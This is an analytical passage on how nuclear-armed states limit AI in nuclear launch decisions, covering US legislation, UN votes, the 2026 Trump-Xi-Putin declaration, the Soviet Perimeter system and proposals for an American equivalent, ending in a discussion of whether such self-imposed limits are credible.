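Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* is another participant's account. The group says it helped develop the provision with staff of both armed services committees, leading a coalition that included former defence officials and former National Security Council staff. It names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as champions. An advocacy group has an interest in claiming credit, and Encode's claim that the law "ensures" human control over the final decision is stronger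 than the law's wording, "should not". The account is more useful on what the campaign accepted, because Encode itself says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

The House passed the defence act by 281 votes to 140 and the Senate by 85 to 14. Those votes are almost no evidence of support for the AI clause, which was a few lines in an act covering about $895 billion of defence spending. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the clause to the Biden-Xi statement of the previous month, though the House had drafted its version before the two presidents met.

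In the same act, Congress adopted a softer form of the posture review's sentence on AI but overruled the review on a missile programme. The review had cancelled the submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, and the administration requested no money for it in fiscal 2025. Congress provided $252 million anyway.

### From Biden to Trump

The policy remained in place after the administration changed in 2025. In testimony that March, after Trump had returned to office, General Cotton promised to keep AI subordinate to human authority. The subject came up again in early 2026, in news stories about the Pentagon's negotiations with the AI company Anthropic. According to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department's position had not changed, that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that nobody was considering handing that decision to AI.

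The spokesperson gave the narrow version of the limit, which McGuire prefers. In May, according to the Arms Control Association, the administration's report for the NPT Review Conference used wider language that also covers informing and executing the president's decisions. The two statements are compatible, but only the second gives a rival a basis for asking about warning software.

Continuity of this kind is common in American nuclear policy. Walter Slocombe, a former undersecretary of defense, told the Atlantic Council audience that one administration could have issued another's posture review with slightly different rhetoric. A limit could survive a change of president because both parties consider it vital or because it requires neither to give anything up.

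Some members of Congress evidently do not think section 1638 is enough. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced an AI Guardrails Act in March 2026, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand later proposed a bill to stop the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. One of the stricter Senate bills would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to carry out a nuclear launch but encourage other uses, declaring that the Pentagon must "aggressively adopt" the technology, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*.

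In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved broader rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The rules emphasise human judgement but also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

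## What other nuclear-armed states say and how they vote

American officials hoped that rivals would copy their limit. Allies needed little persuading, and Britain's June 2022 strategy strongly encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. China said nothing comparable until November 2024, and Russia seems to have waited until 2026. Chinese and Russian officials rarely discuss such choices in public, so we have to infer their motives from doctrine, timing and votes.

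### Why China waited until November 2024

In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, and Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge. In July China suspended arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. On 16 November Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's command arrangements had not visibly changed since the summer, so China probably did not object to the principle and was waiting for a suitable setting, such as a meeting between the two presidents.

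The Communist Party's control of the armed forces helps to explain why China could agree. A machine able to launch missiles by itself would weaken that control, just as a disobedient general would, so Xi gave up nothing by promising not to build one. But the party controlled the armed forces just as firmly in 2022, so this can't explain why China didn't agree then.

China's doctrine may partly explain its reluctance to endorse the American principle of human control on its own. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has long urged the other nuclear powers to do the same. From Beijing's point of view, a pledge about who makes the decision matters less than a pledge not to start a nuclear war. Endorsing only the American principle would have let Washington look responsible while keeping the option of striking first. A country that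 plans to fire only after it has been attacked also has less need to decide within minutes, and so less need for automation. That reassurance has weakened, because China says it is improving its early warning and rapid response. If it adopted launch on warning, its leaders would rely on software to detect that the other side had struck first.

Secrecy probably mattered more. *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. A country with a smaller force has good reason to hide where its weapons are and how they work. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that China and India have released little official information about their nuclear command systems, whereas the United States has published a great deal (survey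 summarised by the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks, 2026).

China defended this reticence in October 2025 in the First Committee, where all UN General Assembly members vote on disarmament texts before the full Assembly does. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), China objected to a Japanese resolution on disarmament, saying that nuclear forces and security conditions differ too much for uniform transparency standards and that transparency measures should be voluntary. It also objected to a reference to the three states with the largest arsenals because it thought the wording would help "a certain nuclear superpower" avoid its own duty to disarm.

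Talks about AI in warning systems would quickly have led to questions about China's radars, satellites and alert levels. The sentence agreed in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it avoids those questions. It also leaves China free to pursue what its strategists call "intelligentised" warfare, which Saltini describes as the use of AI at every level of war.

In return China, which had held out for more than two years, gained some standing. Its leader had settled a nuclear question with the American president as an equal. A year later the General Assembly took note of the affirmation by "China and the United States of America", in that order, and urged other states to make similar declarations.

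Institutional and diplomatic interests explain all this better than a fear of accidental war, which would have given China a reason to agree sooner and ask for more. But China's leaders may worry about false alarms and still refuse to discuss warning software because they fear openness would help the United States destroy their missiles in a first strike.

### Russia's definitions

In its report for the 2026 NPT conference, Russia claimed that human judgement is decisive in nuclear matters. The Arms Control Association, using a machine translation, also quotes a phrase about "strict oversight at the level of the country's highest military and political leadership". That phrase is about who is in charge, so it would suit a leader who wanted to protect his own authority, though it might also suit one who feared a mistaken launch.

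Russia explained its general view of military AI to the United Nations in December 2024. It called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", said that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force, and listed several ways of exercising control. But it objected to undefined terms in international agreements, including "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement", "context-appropriate human control and ...", and technical terms such as "reliability" and "explainability".

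Little more than a year later, Russia used the words "human involvement and judgment" in its own report without defining them. A treaty does need more exact language than a national report, but in effect Russia accepts such words where it alone decides what they mean and rejects them where other governments would have a say.

Russia made a similar argument in the First Committee on 30 October 2025, when it announced that it would vote against a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. It called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. It also considered separating AI from broader strategic stability issues counterproductive, and wanted the subject discussed mainly among states with nuclear weapons. Negotiating on both together would presumably let Russia trade limits on AI for US concessions, such as limits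 on missile defence.

In the same speech Russia rejected a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament and warned that findings reached without Russian experts would carry no authority in Moscow. The resolution on that group was unrelated to AI, which suggests that Russia resists any outside body that might set standards for its nuclear forces. Saltini adds that Russia links progress in AI to its global standing and sovereignty. Russia may also have a more practical reason, because it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership has been killed, and a strict definition of human control might force it to explain how that system works.

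### Britain, France, India and Pakistan

Britain and France have made commitments in some of the broadest wording of any nuclear-armed state, but these probably constrain them little. Both keep missile submarines at sea, so their leaders are under little pressure to launch on warning. The commitments are therefore weak evidence of their motives. According to Saltini, France wants a degree of strategic autonomy in AI, which gives it a reason to resist rules written elsewhere.

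Explaining India's position to the First Committee on 3 November 2025, its delegate said that humans would take "decisions to use nuclear weapons", according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Three months later, at the Conference on Disarmament, India's foreign secretary used the broader phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons". The narrower November wording makes it more likely that the foreign secretary also meant only launch decisions. India also said that AI could improve nuclear command and control, and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

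Pakistan has gone further than India in its stated positions. It supports "meaningful human control", the term Russia rejects, and it has endorsed an international text with the same broad wording that Britain and France use. Pakistan may be glad to support a general rule but wary of describing its own procedures, because India is a much larger rival next door.

### Israel and North Korea

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly publish a policy on how it would decide to use them. It voted against the Mexican resolution. In statements on 30 October and 3 November, it explained its votes on five other nuclear texts but did not mention this one. We would expect this silence from a government that avoids admitting it has a nuclear command system, so we can infer almost nothing from it about Israel's view of AI.

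North Korea, by contrast, adopted a law in September 2022 that provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatic" could mean that a machine would launch the missiles, but it could equally refer to standing orders that officers would carry out. Either way, the threat is meant to deter an attack on Kim Jong Un, and it shows how a leader who insists on sole control may still arrange for retaliation after his death. North Korea also voted against the Mexican resolution.

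### The nuclear clause in 2023 and 2024

Until recently, governments' discussions of AI in war focused mostly on autonomous weapons. SIPRI notes that since 2023 they have paid more attention to military AI as a whole, both at the United Nations and at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. These discussions gave nuclear-armed states a chance to put their separate promises into shared texts.

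The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. The first version reportedly repeated the sentence on human control from the 2022 working paper, but the version that other governments endorsed that November reportedly left it out. The removal by itself fits two explanations. The sponsors may have cut the sentence because hardly any of the endorsing countries could apply it, since most have no nuclear weapons. Or a nuclear-armed government may have wanted to keep nuclear matters out of a document open to everyone.

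According to the Arms Control Association, the Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 REAIM summit in South Korea repeats the 2022 wording and calls such control "especially crucial". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. The Association records no endorsement by China, Russia or India.

China did not accept the wider wording in September but accepted the narrower wording in Lima in November. This is some evidence that China, not the United States, wanted the Lima sentence kept short. It isn't conclusive, because Biden had two months left in office and his officials may have offered the short version to secure an agreement before he left.

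### The vote on resolution 80/23

Mexico's resolution was the General Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico began consultations in July 2025 and told the First Committee that the text would create no new body or process and cost the United Nations nothing. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025), written for a disarmament campaign group, reports that the committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

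The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish and implement policies saying that these systems will not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use. It also asks those states to report voluntarily to relevant forums on what they have done, "without prejudice to national security". The resolution calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and places the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, where Mexico could propose a second resolution.

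No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, as press reports and commentaries said. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine countries that voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore.

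The Assembly adopted two related resolutions on the same day, one on military AI in general and one on autonomous weapons. Comparing the three votes helps show whether a government objected to UN rules on AI or only to this nuclear text. The United Nations names the countries that voted against the two wider resolutions or abstained. In the table, "Not opposed" means that a country is on neither list and so very probably voted in favour.

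| State | AI in nuclear command systems | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| France | Against | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| China | Abstained | Not opposed | Abstained |
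| India | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Not opposed | Not opposed |

Four states rejected all three resolutions, so their vote against the nuclear one is weak evidence of any objection specific to nuclear weapons. The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 but changed its vote in 2025 because the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Bjertén and Varella quote the American delegation as adding that deciding the future of AI at the United Nations would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Britain and France, by contrast, accepted UN discussion of AI in every other kind of weapon and refused it only for nuclear command.

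### Vague wording, outside rules or freedom to use AI

Russia and India both complained, reasonably, that states do not agree on what the key terms mean. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text neglected the particular problems of keeping human control over nuclear weapons. But in the same resolution the Assembly called for "common understandings" on keeping human control, which governments worried about undefined terms should welcome. Russia and India have also published undefined terms of their own.

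China's reasons for abstaining are harder to judge. RSIS reports that they resembled those of the other nuclear powers. The request to publish policies and explain how they work in practice would also have conflicted with the objection to uniform transparency that China had just raised against Japan's text. By abstaining, China avoided endorsing that request without voting against a resolution that cited its own agreement with the United States. Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it cited their commitments too.

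Dislike of outside rules explains Russia's vote well. Russia said that states with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion, and its later behaviour suggests that it objected less to the content than to being told what to do. In October 2025 it voted, in effect, against a request that nuclear-weapon states publish a policy of human control. By April 2026 it had published one in its NPT report, apparently for the first time. The resolution may have prompted this statement, though Russia could already have been planning it for the NPT conference.

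The resolution isn't binding, and any reporting would be voluntary. Mennesson and Harjani, writing for RSIS, think the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This explanation is reasonable, because once the Assembly has called for human control over command systems, other governments can ask every year what each nuclear power has done about it.

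In a joint explanation that France delivered on 31 October, Britain, France and the United States gave another reason for voting no. According to RSIS's summary, they complained that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control. The complaint is accurate, since the resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not uses such as catching false alarms or repairing communications. The three governments presumably want to keep the option of using AI for such purposes.

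Two American allies without nuclear weapons had the same concern, but neither voted against the text. Australia said it could have been more balanced but voted for it because it sent an "important demand signal" about human control. Japan abstained, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities. Australia, however, has no nuclear command system and gave up nothing by voting yes. The same is true of the other supporters. The 118 votes in favor therefore show what these states want the nuclear powers to do, but not whether they would accept the same restrictions if they had nuclear weapons themselves.

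A wish to use AI is compatible with either motive. Saltini's research suggests that states may also want AI because they fear a rival will adopt it first, a fear that could push them to adopt systems before anyone has shown that they are reliable. The best explanation for the British and French votes is that both states want to remain free to use AI and prefer their own wording. A year earlier they had endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which is about as demanding as the resolution but repeats the sentence they had written with the United States in 2022.

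Some of the resistance to 80/23 probably came from a familiar dispute over disarmament rather than from views about AI. The resolution opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and its central demand applies "pending" that elimination. France regularly objects to disarmament texts that, in its view, ignore the strategic context. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Almost the same number of states voted for 80/23, but far fewer voted against it. Japan, for instance, opposed the resolution on the ban treaty but only abstained on 80/23.

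Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition on disarmament to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". If Egypt is right, softer wording alone was not enough to win their support.

The nuclear powers could still have taken up the subject among themselves, as Russia suggested, but in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. By then, a government that wanted agreed definitions and objected only to the forum had had more than half a year to propose another one.

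### The NPT conference and the Shenzhen declaration

The NPT Review Conference in the spring of 2026 suited the five recognised nuclear powers better, because it works by consensus and any of them can block a text. Even so, they did not agree on common language about AI. ICAN France reported that the references to AI had grown weaker by the final draft, but that does not show which governments objected, because a chair trying to save an agreement may also cut whatever looks contentious.

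On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first time the leaders of the three countries had held talks together. They issued a joint statement called "Declaration toward Peace", as Anews' *China, Russia, US say nuclear war cannot be won* (2026) reported. It has four points:

- The three countries will promote reform of the United Nations.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
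- They uphold the immunity of state officials and say that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its authority.
- They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The declaration does not mention AI. Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) printed a full Greek translation and noted the omission. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) reported that the White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries published similar versions that differ mainly in the order of the names. It is therefore very unlikely that only one version has a clause on AI. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but if they did, the pledge was made outside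 the declaration.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The remark was about AI in general and covered the United States and China but not Russia, so it fits better with the separate US-China dialogue on AI than with any promise about nuclear weapons.

All three governments had already affirmed some form of human control, so they could easily have repeated it in the declaration. They may have left it out because Russia still refused to treat AI separately from strategic stability, because the United States no longer wanted shared language on the subject, or because nobody thought of it. The declaration is short, and it also omits the wars in Ukraine and Iran. We can't tell the reason from the text, but three governments determined to reassure one another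 about automated launch would probably have included a sentence on human control.

The leaders also conceded little in what they did include. Ozimek points out that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the same words about nuclear war in 1985. The Korea Times reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. The leaders gave no timetable for their dialogue and announced no arms control talks, which China continues to reject while its arsenal is so much smaller.

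The dialogue does, however, meet the conditions Russia set out in 2025, because it would involve only states with nuclear weapons and could deal with AI as one part of strategic stability. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi spoke in Shenzhen of open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. False warnings from automated systems would fit that agenda. Russia's complaint about undefined terms would look much more sincere if it raised the definition of human control there.

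## When leaders chose automation: the Soviet Perimeter system and proposals to copy it

Russia says that human judgement is decisive in nuclear matters, but Ford believes it still keeps in service Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders are dead. Perimeter is the known system closest to automated retaliation, an arrangement that launches nuclear weapons, or enables their launch, when set conditions hold and leaders cannot give the order. People often call Perimeter "Dead Hand", though some use that name only for a fully automatic version.

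### From the switch to the command rockets

Two American journalists, David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson, wrote the best-known accounts. Both drew on Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who worked on the system in 1984. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman explained that a Soviet leader who received warning of an imminent strike could switch Perimeter on and so pass the decision to retaliate to someone else. The decision went to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow, who had a checklist of three questions:

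- Is the switch on?
- Have all communications with the Kremlin and the military commanders failed?
- Do seismic and other sensors show that nuclear weapons have struck?

If all three answers were yes, the officers could launch command rockets, which would launch the main missiles. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, said several command rockets would go into orbit and transmit launch codes to every remaining missile. The command rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, while those of ordinary missiles were built for more than 100.

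The United States had developed its own rocket for broadcasting launch codes in the 1960s, but Perimeter also let a leader arrange retaliation before an attack and leave the rest to sensors and a few officers. It came into service in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

Accounts differ on how quickly the officers would get their authority. According to a passage from Thompson's article quoted in the blog post *The Doomsday Machine* (2009), they would get it as soon as the line to the General Staff went dead. Horowitz and colleagues describe a delay of 15 minutes to an hour, which would give surviving leaders a chance to restore contact and stop the launch.

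Requiring several conditions at once is less safe than it looks, because one event could satisfy two of them. If a warhead exploded by accident near a command centre, it would set off the sensors and might also cut the communication lines. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system stayed off except in a crisis. An earthquake probably would not trigger the sensors he listed, which were for light, radioactivity and air pressure, but other accounts include seismic sensors.

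American war plans created a further danger. Ford reports that in 1982–83 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit that studied, among other things, jamming Soviet command networks and feeding false signals into them. If a war had begun, Perimeter had been on and one nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil, successful jamming could have met the last condition while the Soviet leaders were still alive. American planners could not have allowed for this because, according to Hoffman, the United States learned about Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

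### Did a person have to act?

Korobushin told his interviewer in December 1992 that the system would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger, and that both his institute's director and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, apparently after he became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized".

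If Surikov was right, Korobushin described a fully automatic system after persuading the armed forces not to build one. Korobushin may have meant only that nobody in Moscow needed to push a button, or he may have exaggerated. He was answering a question about American plans to target Soviet leaders, and he wanted to show that such plans would have been futile. Both interviews survive as summaries based on notes, so we can't rely on their exact wording to settle the matter.

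Horowitz and colleagues found that other former officials also disagreed. Some said the Soviet Union had studied Perimeter but never put it into operation, though they may have been talking only about the fully automatic version.

The account with a human crew is better supported. Surikov had little reason to invent a story in which his superiors rejected his design. Yarynich had worked on the system, and Hoffman also reports that the Soviets drew up plans for full automation and then dropped them. But the later accounts are not independent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes an official in a protected bunker but cites Thompson, who relied heavily on Yarynich. All this evidence also concerns the 1980s. In 2009 Yarynich said that engineers were continually upgrading the system and that he was not sure whether the crew would now use a button or some kind of key. An upgrade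 could have removed the crew without outsiders knowing.

Perimeter has a human in the loop if a crew operates it. But the officers would have sensor readings and a checklist, and no contact with anyone who could tell them more. In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." So the crew was more than a formality, at least if other officers shared his doubts.

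### Why Soviet leaders wanted it

From the late 1970s Soviet leaders feared "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Washington encouraged this fear, according to Hoffman. In 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, a directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and Pentagon officials leaked that part so that Moscow would know. The United States then prepared to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin believed might reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

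Soviet procedures needed more time than that. According to Korobushin, satellites would spot an American strategic missile about 30 minutes before impact, but officers treated an attack as confirmed only after radar had tracked it, with about 14 minutes left. An order then took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so leaders could spend ten minutes deciding and still launch in time, but a Pershing could have landed before they finished deciding.

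Private records suggest that the fear was sincere. Hoffman read the agendas of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission for the third quarter of 1983. The commission held about 20 meetings on the Pershings and none on the plan for a missile shield that President Reagan had announced that March.

A computer program called VRYAN may have made the fear worse. The KGB developed it to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues say intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched what their leaders already believed, so its assessments reinforced the leaders' suspicions.

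The designers also wanted to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on warning. According to excerpts from Thompson's article in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, said the system was meant to stop their own side from launching too early or, as Zheleznyakov put it, "to cool down all these hotheads". A leader who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether the warning was real.

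An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 90 of 1,000 alarms are real, the same proportion as in the earlier calculation about false alarms, and that a leader who waits manages to retaliate after half of the real attacks without Perimeter and after nine in ten with it. Suppose also that Perimeter launches by mistake after one in every 1,000 false alarms.

| Leader's response to each alarm | Mistaken launches in 910 false alarms | Retaliation after 90 real attacks |
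|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 910 | 90 |
| Wait, without Perimeter | 0 | 45 |
| Switch on Perimeter and wait | About 1 | 81 |

Perimeter greatly reduces the danger if the leader would otherwise have launched, but slightly increases it if the leader would have waited anyway. The benefit therefore depends on whether Soviet leaders trusted the system enough to change their behaviour, and Surikov's testimony gives reason for doubt. He said that the basic Soviet position was to strike first, because the best-informed leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Korobushin disagreed, insisting that nobody on his side was capable of starting a nuclear war.

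Secrecy also limited Perimeter's benefit, because automated retaliation can deter or coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it. Hoffman calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake, and Yarynich thought so too. Hoffman suggests that the Soviets hid the system because they feared the Americans would target it, but admits he has no proof. If its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, as Horowitz and colleagues report, there was less need to publicise it, but the secrecy still meant that the Americans could not take it into account in a crisis.

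### What Perimeter implies about motives

Fear of accidental war is normally a reason to restrict automation, but in the Soviet case it was an argument for more automation, because leaders with only minutes to decide might launch on a false alarm. A state can therefore sincerely want to avoid accidental war and still build a system that comes close to launching by itself. It is most likely to do so when its leaders or their communications are easy to destroy.

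Soviet leaders gave up only limited authority through Perimeter. One of them had to switch it on, and its officers could then act only if the leaders were dead or out of contact. Schwartz and Horowitz put Perimeter in the same category as the launch authority that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated to their officers.

Some leaders may also have been glad to share the burden. General Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer, told Hines and colleagues that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide on using nuclear weapons, and that Brezhnev left military decisions to his defence minister. Brezhnev died before Perimeter was finished, so his behaviour doesn't explain its final design, but it is a counterexample to Ford's view that leaders would refuse to hand over their most important power. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was attractive partly because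 it removed "unique responsibility" from senior politicians and the military.

The rejection of the automatic trigger is more revealing. Hoffman says the Soviets thought it too risky to leave the decision to computers. They acted on this fear of accidents even though a crew that hesitated might let an American attack go unanswered. Keeping the crew also didn't protect the power of political leaders, who would presumably be dead by the time the crew had to decide.

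But institutional interests could have led to the same choice. By Surikov's account, missile industry officials approved the trigger and officers rejected it. The trigger would have given the industry a project, and rejecting it kept an important job for military personnel. Surikov gave no reason for Akhromeyev's decision. Hoffman's explanation is more convincing, though, because the officers accepted less certain retaliation when they rejected the trigger, and they could have kept their jobs in the bunker as supervisors of an automatic system.

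### An American Dead Hand

In a 2019 article for War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed a similar system for the United States. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would give much less warning than the ballistic missiles the United States had designed its procedures for. The president might not have time to hear the evidence, decide and send an order, and an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike first. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack and direct the response, following decisions made in advance.

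Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, publicly rejected the idea that September. One weakness of the proposal is its assumption that the president has to respond before the missiles land. With submarines at sea, the president could wait to respond, whether the missiles took 30 minutes or five to arrive. A fast attack might still kill the president, but the United States has other ways to deal with that, including airborne command posts. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the United States also introduced a communications system in 1968 that, once a person had activated it, could transmit launch orders even if an attack then destroyed the command centres.

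The proposal could also be more dangerous than Perimeter, which waits for evidence of nuclear explosions. A system meant to save time would presumably have to act on warning data before anything had exploded. The training tape that fooled American computers in 1979 could not have triggered Perimeter's seismic and radiation sensors, but it might well have triggered a system that relied on radar and satellites. An enemy, or a third country hoping to start a war between others, could also try to deceive the software. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that false data could make neural networks give wrong answers with high confidence, and that nobody knew how to fix this.

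The case for automation would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that he was profoundly worried AI would help sensors detect them, and that the United States could not count on hiding them even for the next five to ten years. Vaddi did not think such detection was close. If McGuire is right, waiting would be riskier and a president would have less time to decide. Even then, the United States could give more officers authority to retaliate, as it did during the Cold War, instead of handing the decision to software.

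### Does Russia need what the United States does not?

McGuire thinks an automated system may suit Russia but would be a mistake for the United States. He says Russia built one because it does not trust its people to use nuclear weapons and has a less professional military. American officers train extensively to carry out a president's order, and the U.S. government has planned for an attack that kills the leadership.

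His conclusion about the United States is reasonable, but Soviet sources do not fully support his explanation for Russia. Surikov said leaders doubted their missiles, launchers and communications, and Hoffman emphasises the short flight time of the Pershings. If the main problem had been disobedient officers, the fully automatic trigger would have been the obvious fix, yet Akhromeyev rejected it. Perimeter did let an order bypass many layers of command, so fewer people had to obey, but the few who remained in the bunker became indispensable.

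Horowitz and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that states turn to risky automation when they doubt their ability to strike back. That would explain Soviet interest in the 1980s without assuming that Russian officers are unreliable. It also means Russia's need for automation is not permanent. Ford notes that Russia now relies heavily on mobile missiles, which are hard to find, and keeps its submarines in protected waters near home. These forces make automated retaliation less necessary, unless AI helps the United States find them.

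The same reasoning applies to China. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials fear they would not detect a sudden attack on their nuclear forces, and worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, whereas American officials worry more about a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues also suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Either fear might lead a state to want a system like Perimeter, whatever it has promised, but neither shows that China has one.

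### After all-out war has begun

Ford's exception for a war that is already all-out concerns damage limitation, which is strategists' term for destroying as many of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as possible before the enemy can use them. He argues that this is largely a mechanical task, in which speed matters much more than fear, ambition or moral judgement. He also points out that people already let simple devices kill without a further decision. An anti-tank mine, for example, goes off at a weight its designers chose, without anyone approving the explosion.

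But someone would have to decide that the war had become all-out. After a few nuclear explosions, a president might not know whether the enemy planned to stop there. If software then began hunting the enemy's remaining weapons, the enemy would have a strong reason to launch them before losing them, and a limited war could become all-out. Ford himself expects machines to be bad at judging how an opponent will react, and that judgment would matter as long as the enemy still had weapons it might hold back.

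Perimeter makes this worse. Attacking Russian command posts would help an American system limit damage, because those posts direct the remaining missiles. But if Perimeter were on, destroying them could cut the communications it checks, and the crew in the bunker would then have authority to launch everything Russia had left.

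## Whether a limit a state sets for itself can be believed

The Soviet Union ran Perimeter for years before the United States found out about it. A government therefore has to consider that a rival with an official limit may be hiding a similar system, or might build one if frightened enough. The limits are unilateral restraint, which a state sets for itself without a binding agreement, even where two or three governments announced them together. Such a limit is a credible commitment only if the state benefits from keeping it or would be harmed by breaking it.

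### Cheap talk, sunk costs and tied hands

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that the sender can send and go back on without penalty. Honest and dishonest governments can both send such a message, so it does little to tell them apart. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their words more informative. They can sink costs, which means spending up front on something such as mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by creating "audience costs", the political punishment they would suffer at home if they did not do what they said.

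Money a leader has already spent, a sunk cost, suggests that the leader cared about the matter but doesn't make a promise harder to break later. An audience cost ties the leader's hands by making the promise harder to break, whatever the leader felt when making it. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, therefore links sunk costs with signalling and tied hands with commitment.

States gave up almost nothing to set their official limits on AI. No government has announced abandoning a weapon or programme to do so, and Pentagon officials reportedly wondered why anyone would want to do what the American limit forbade.

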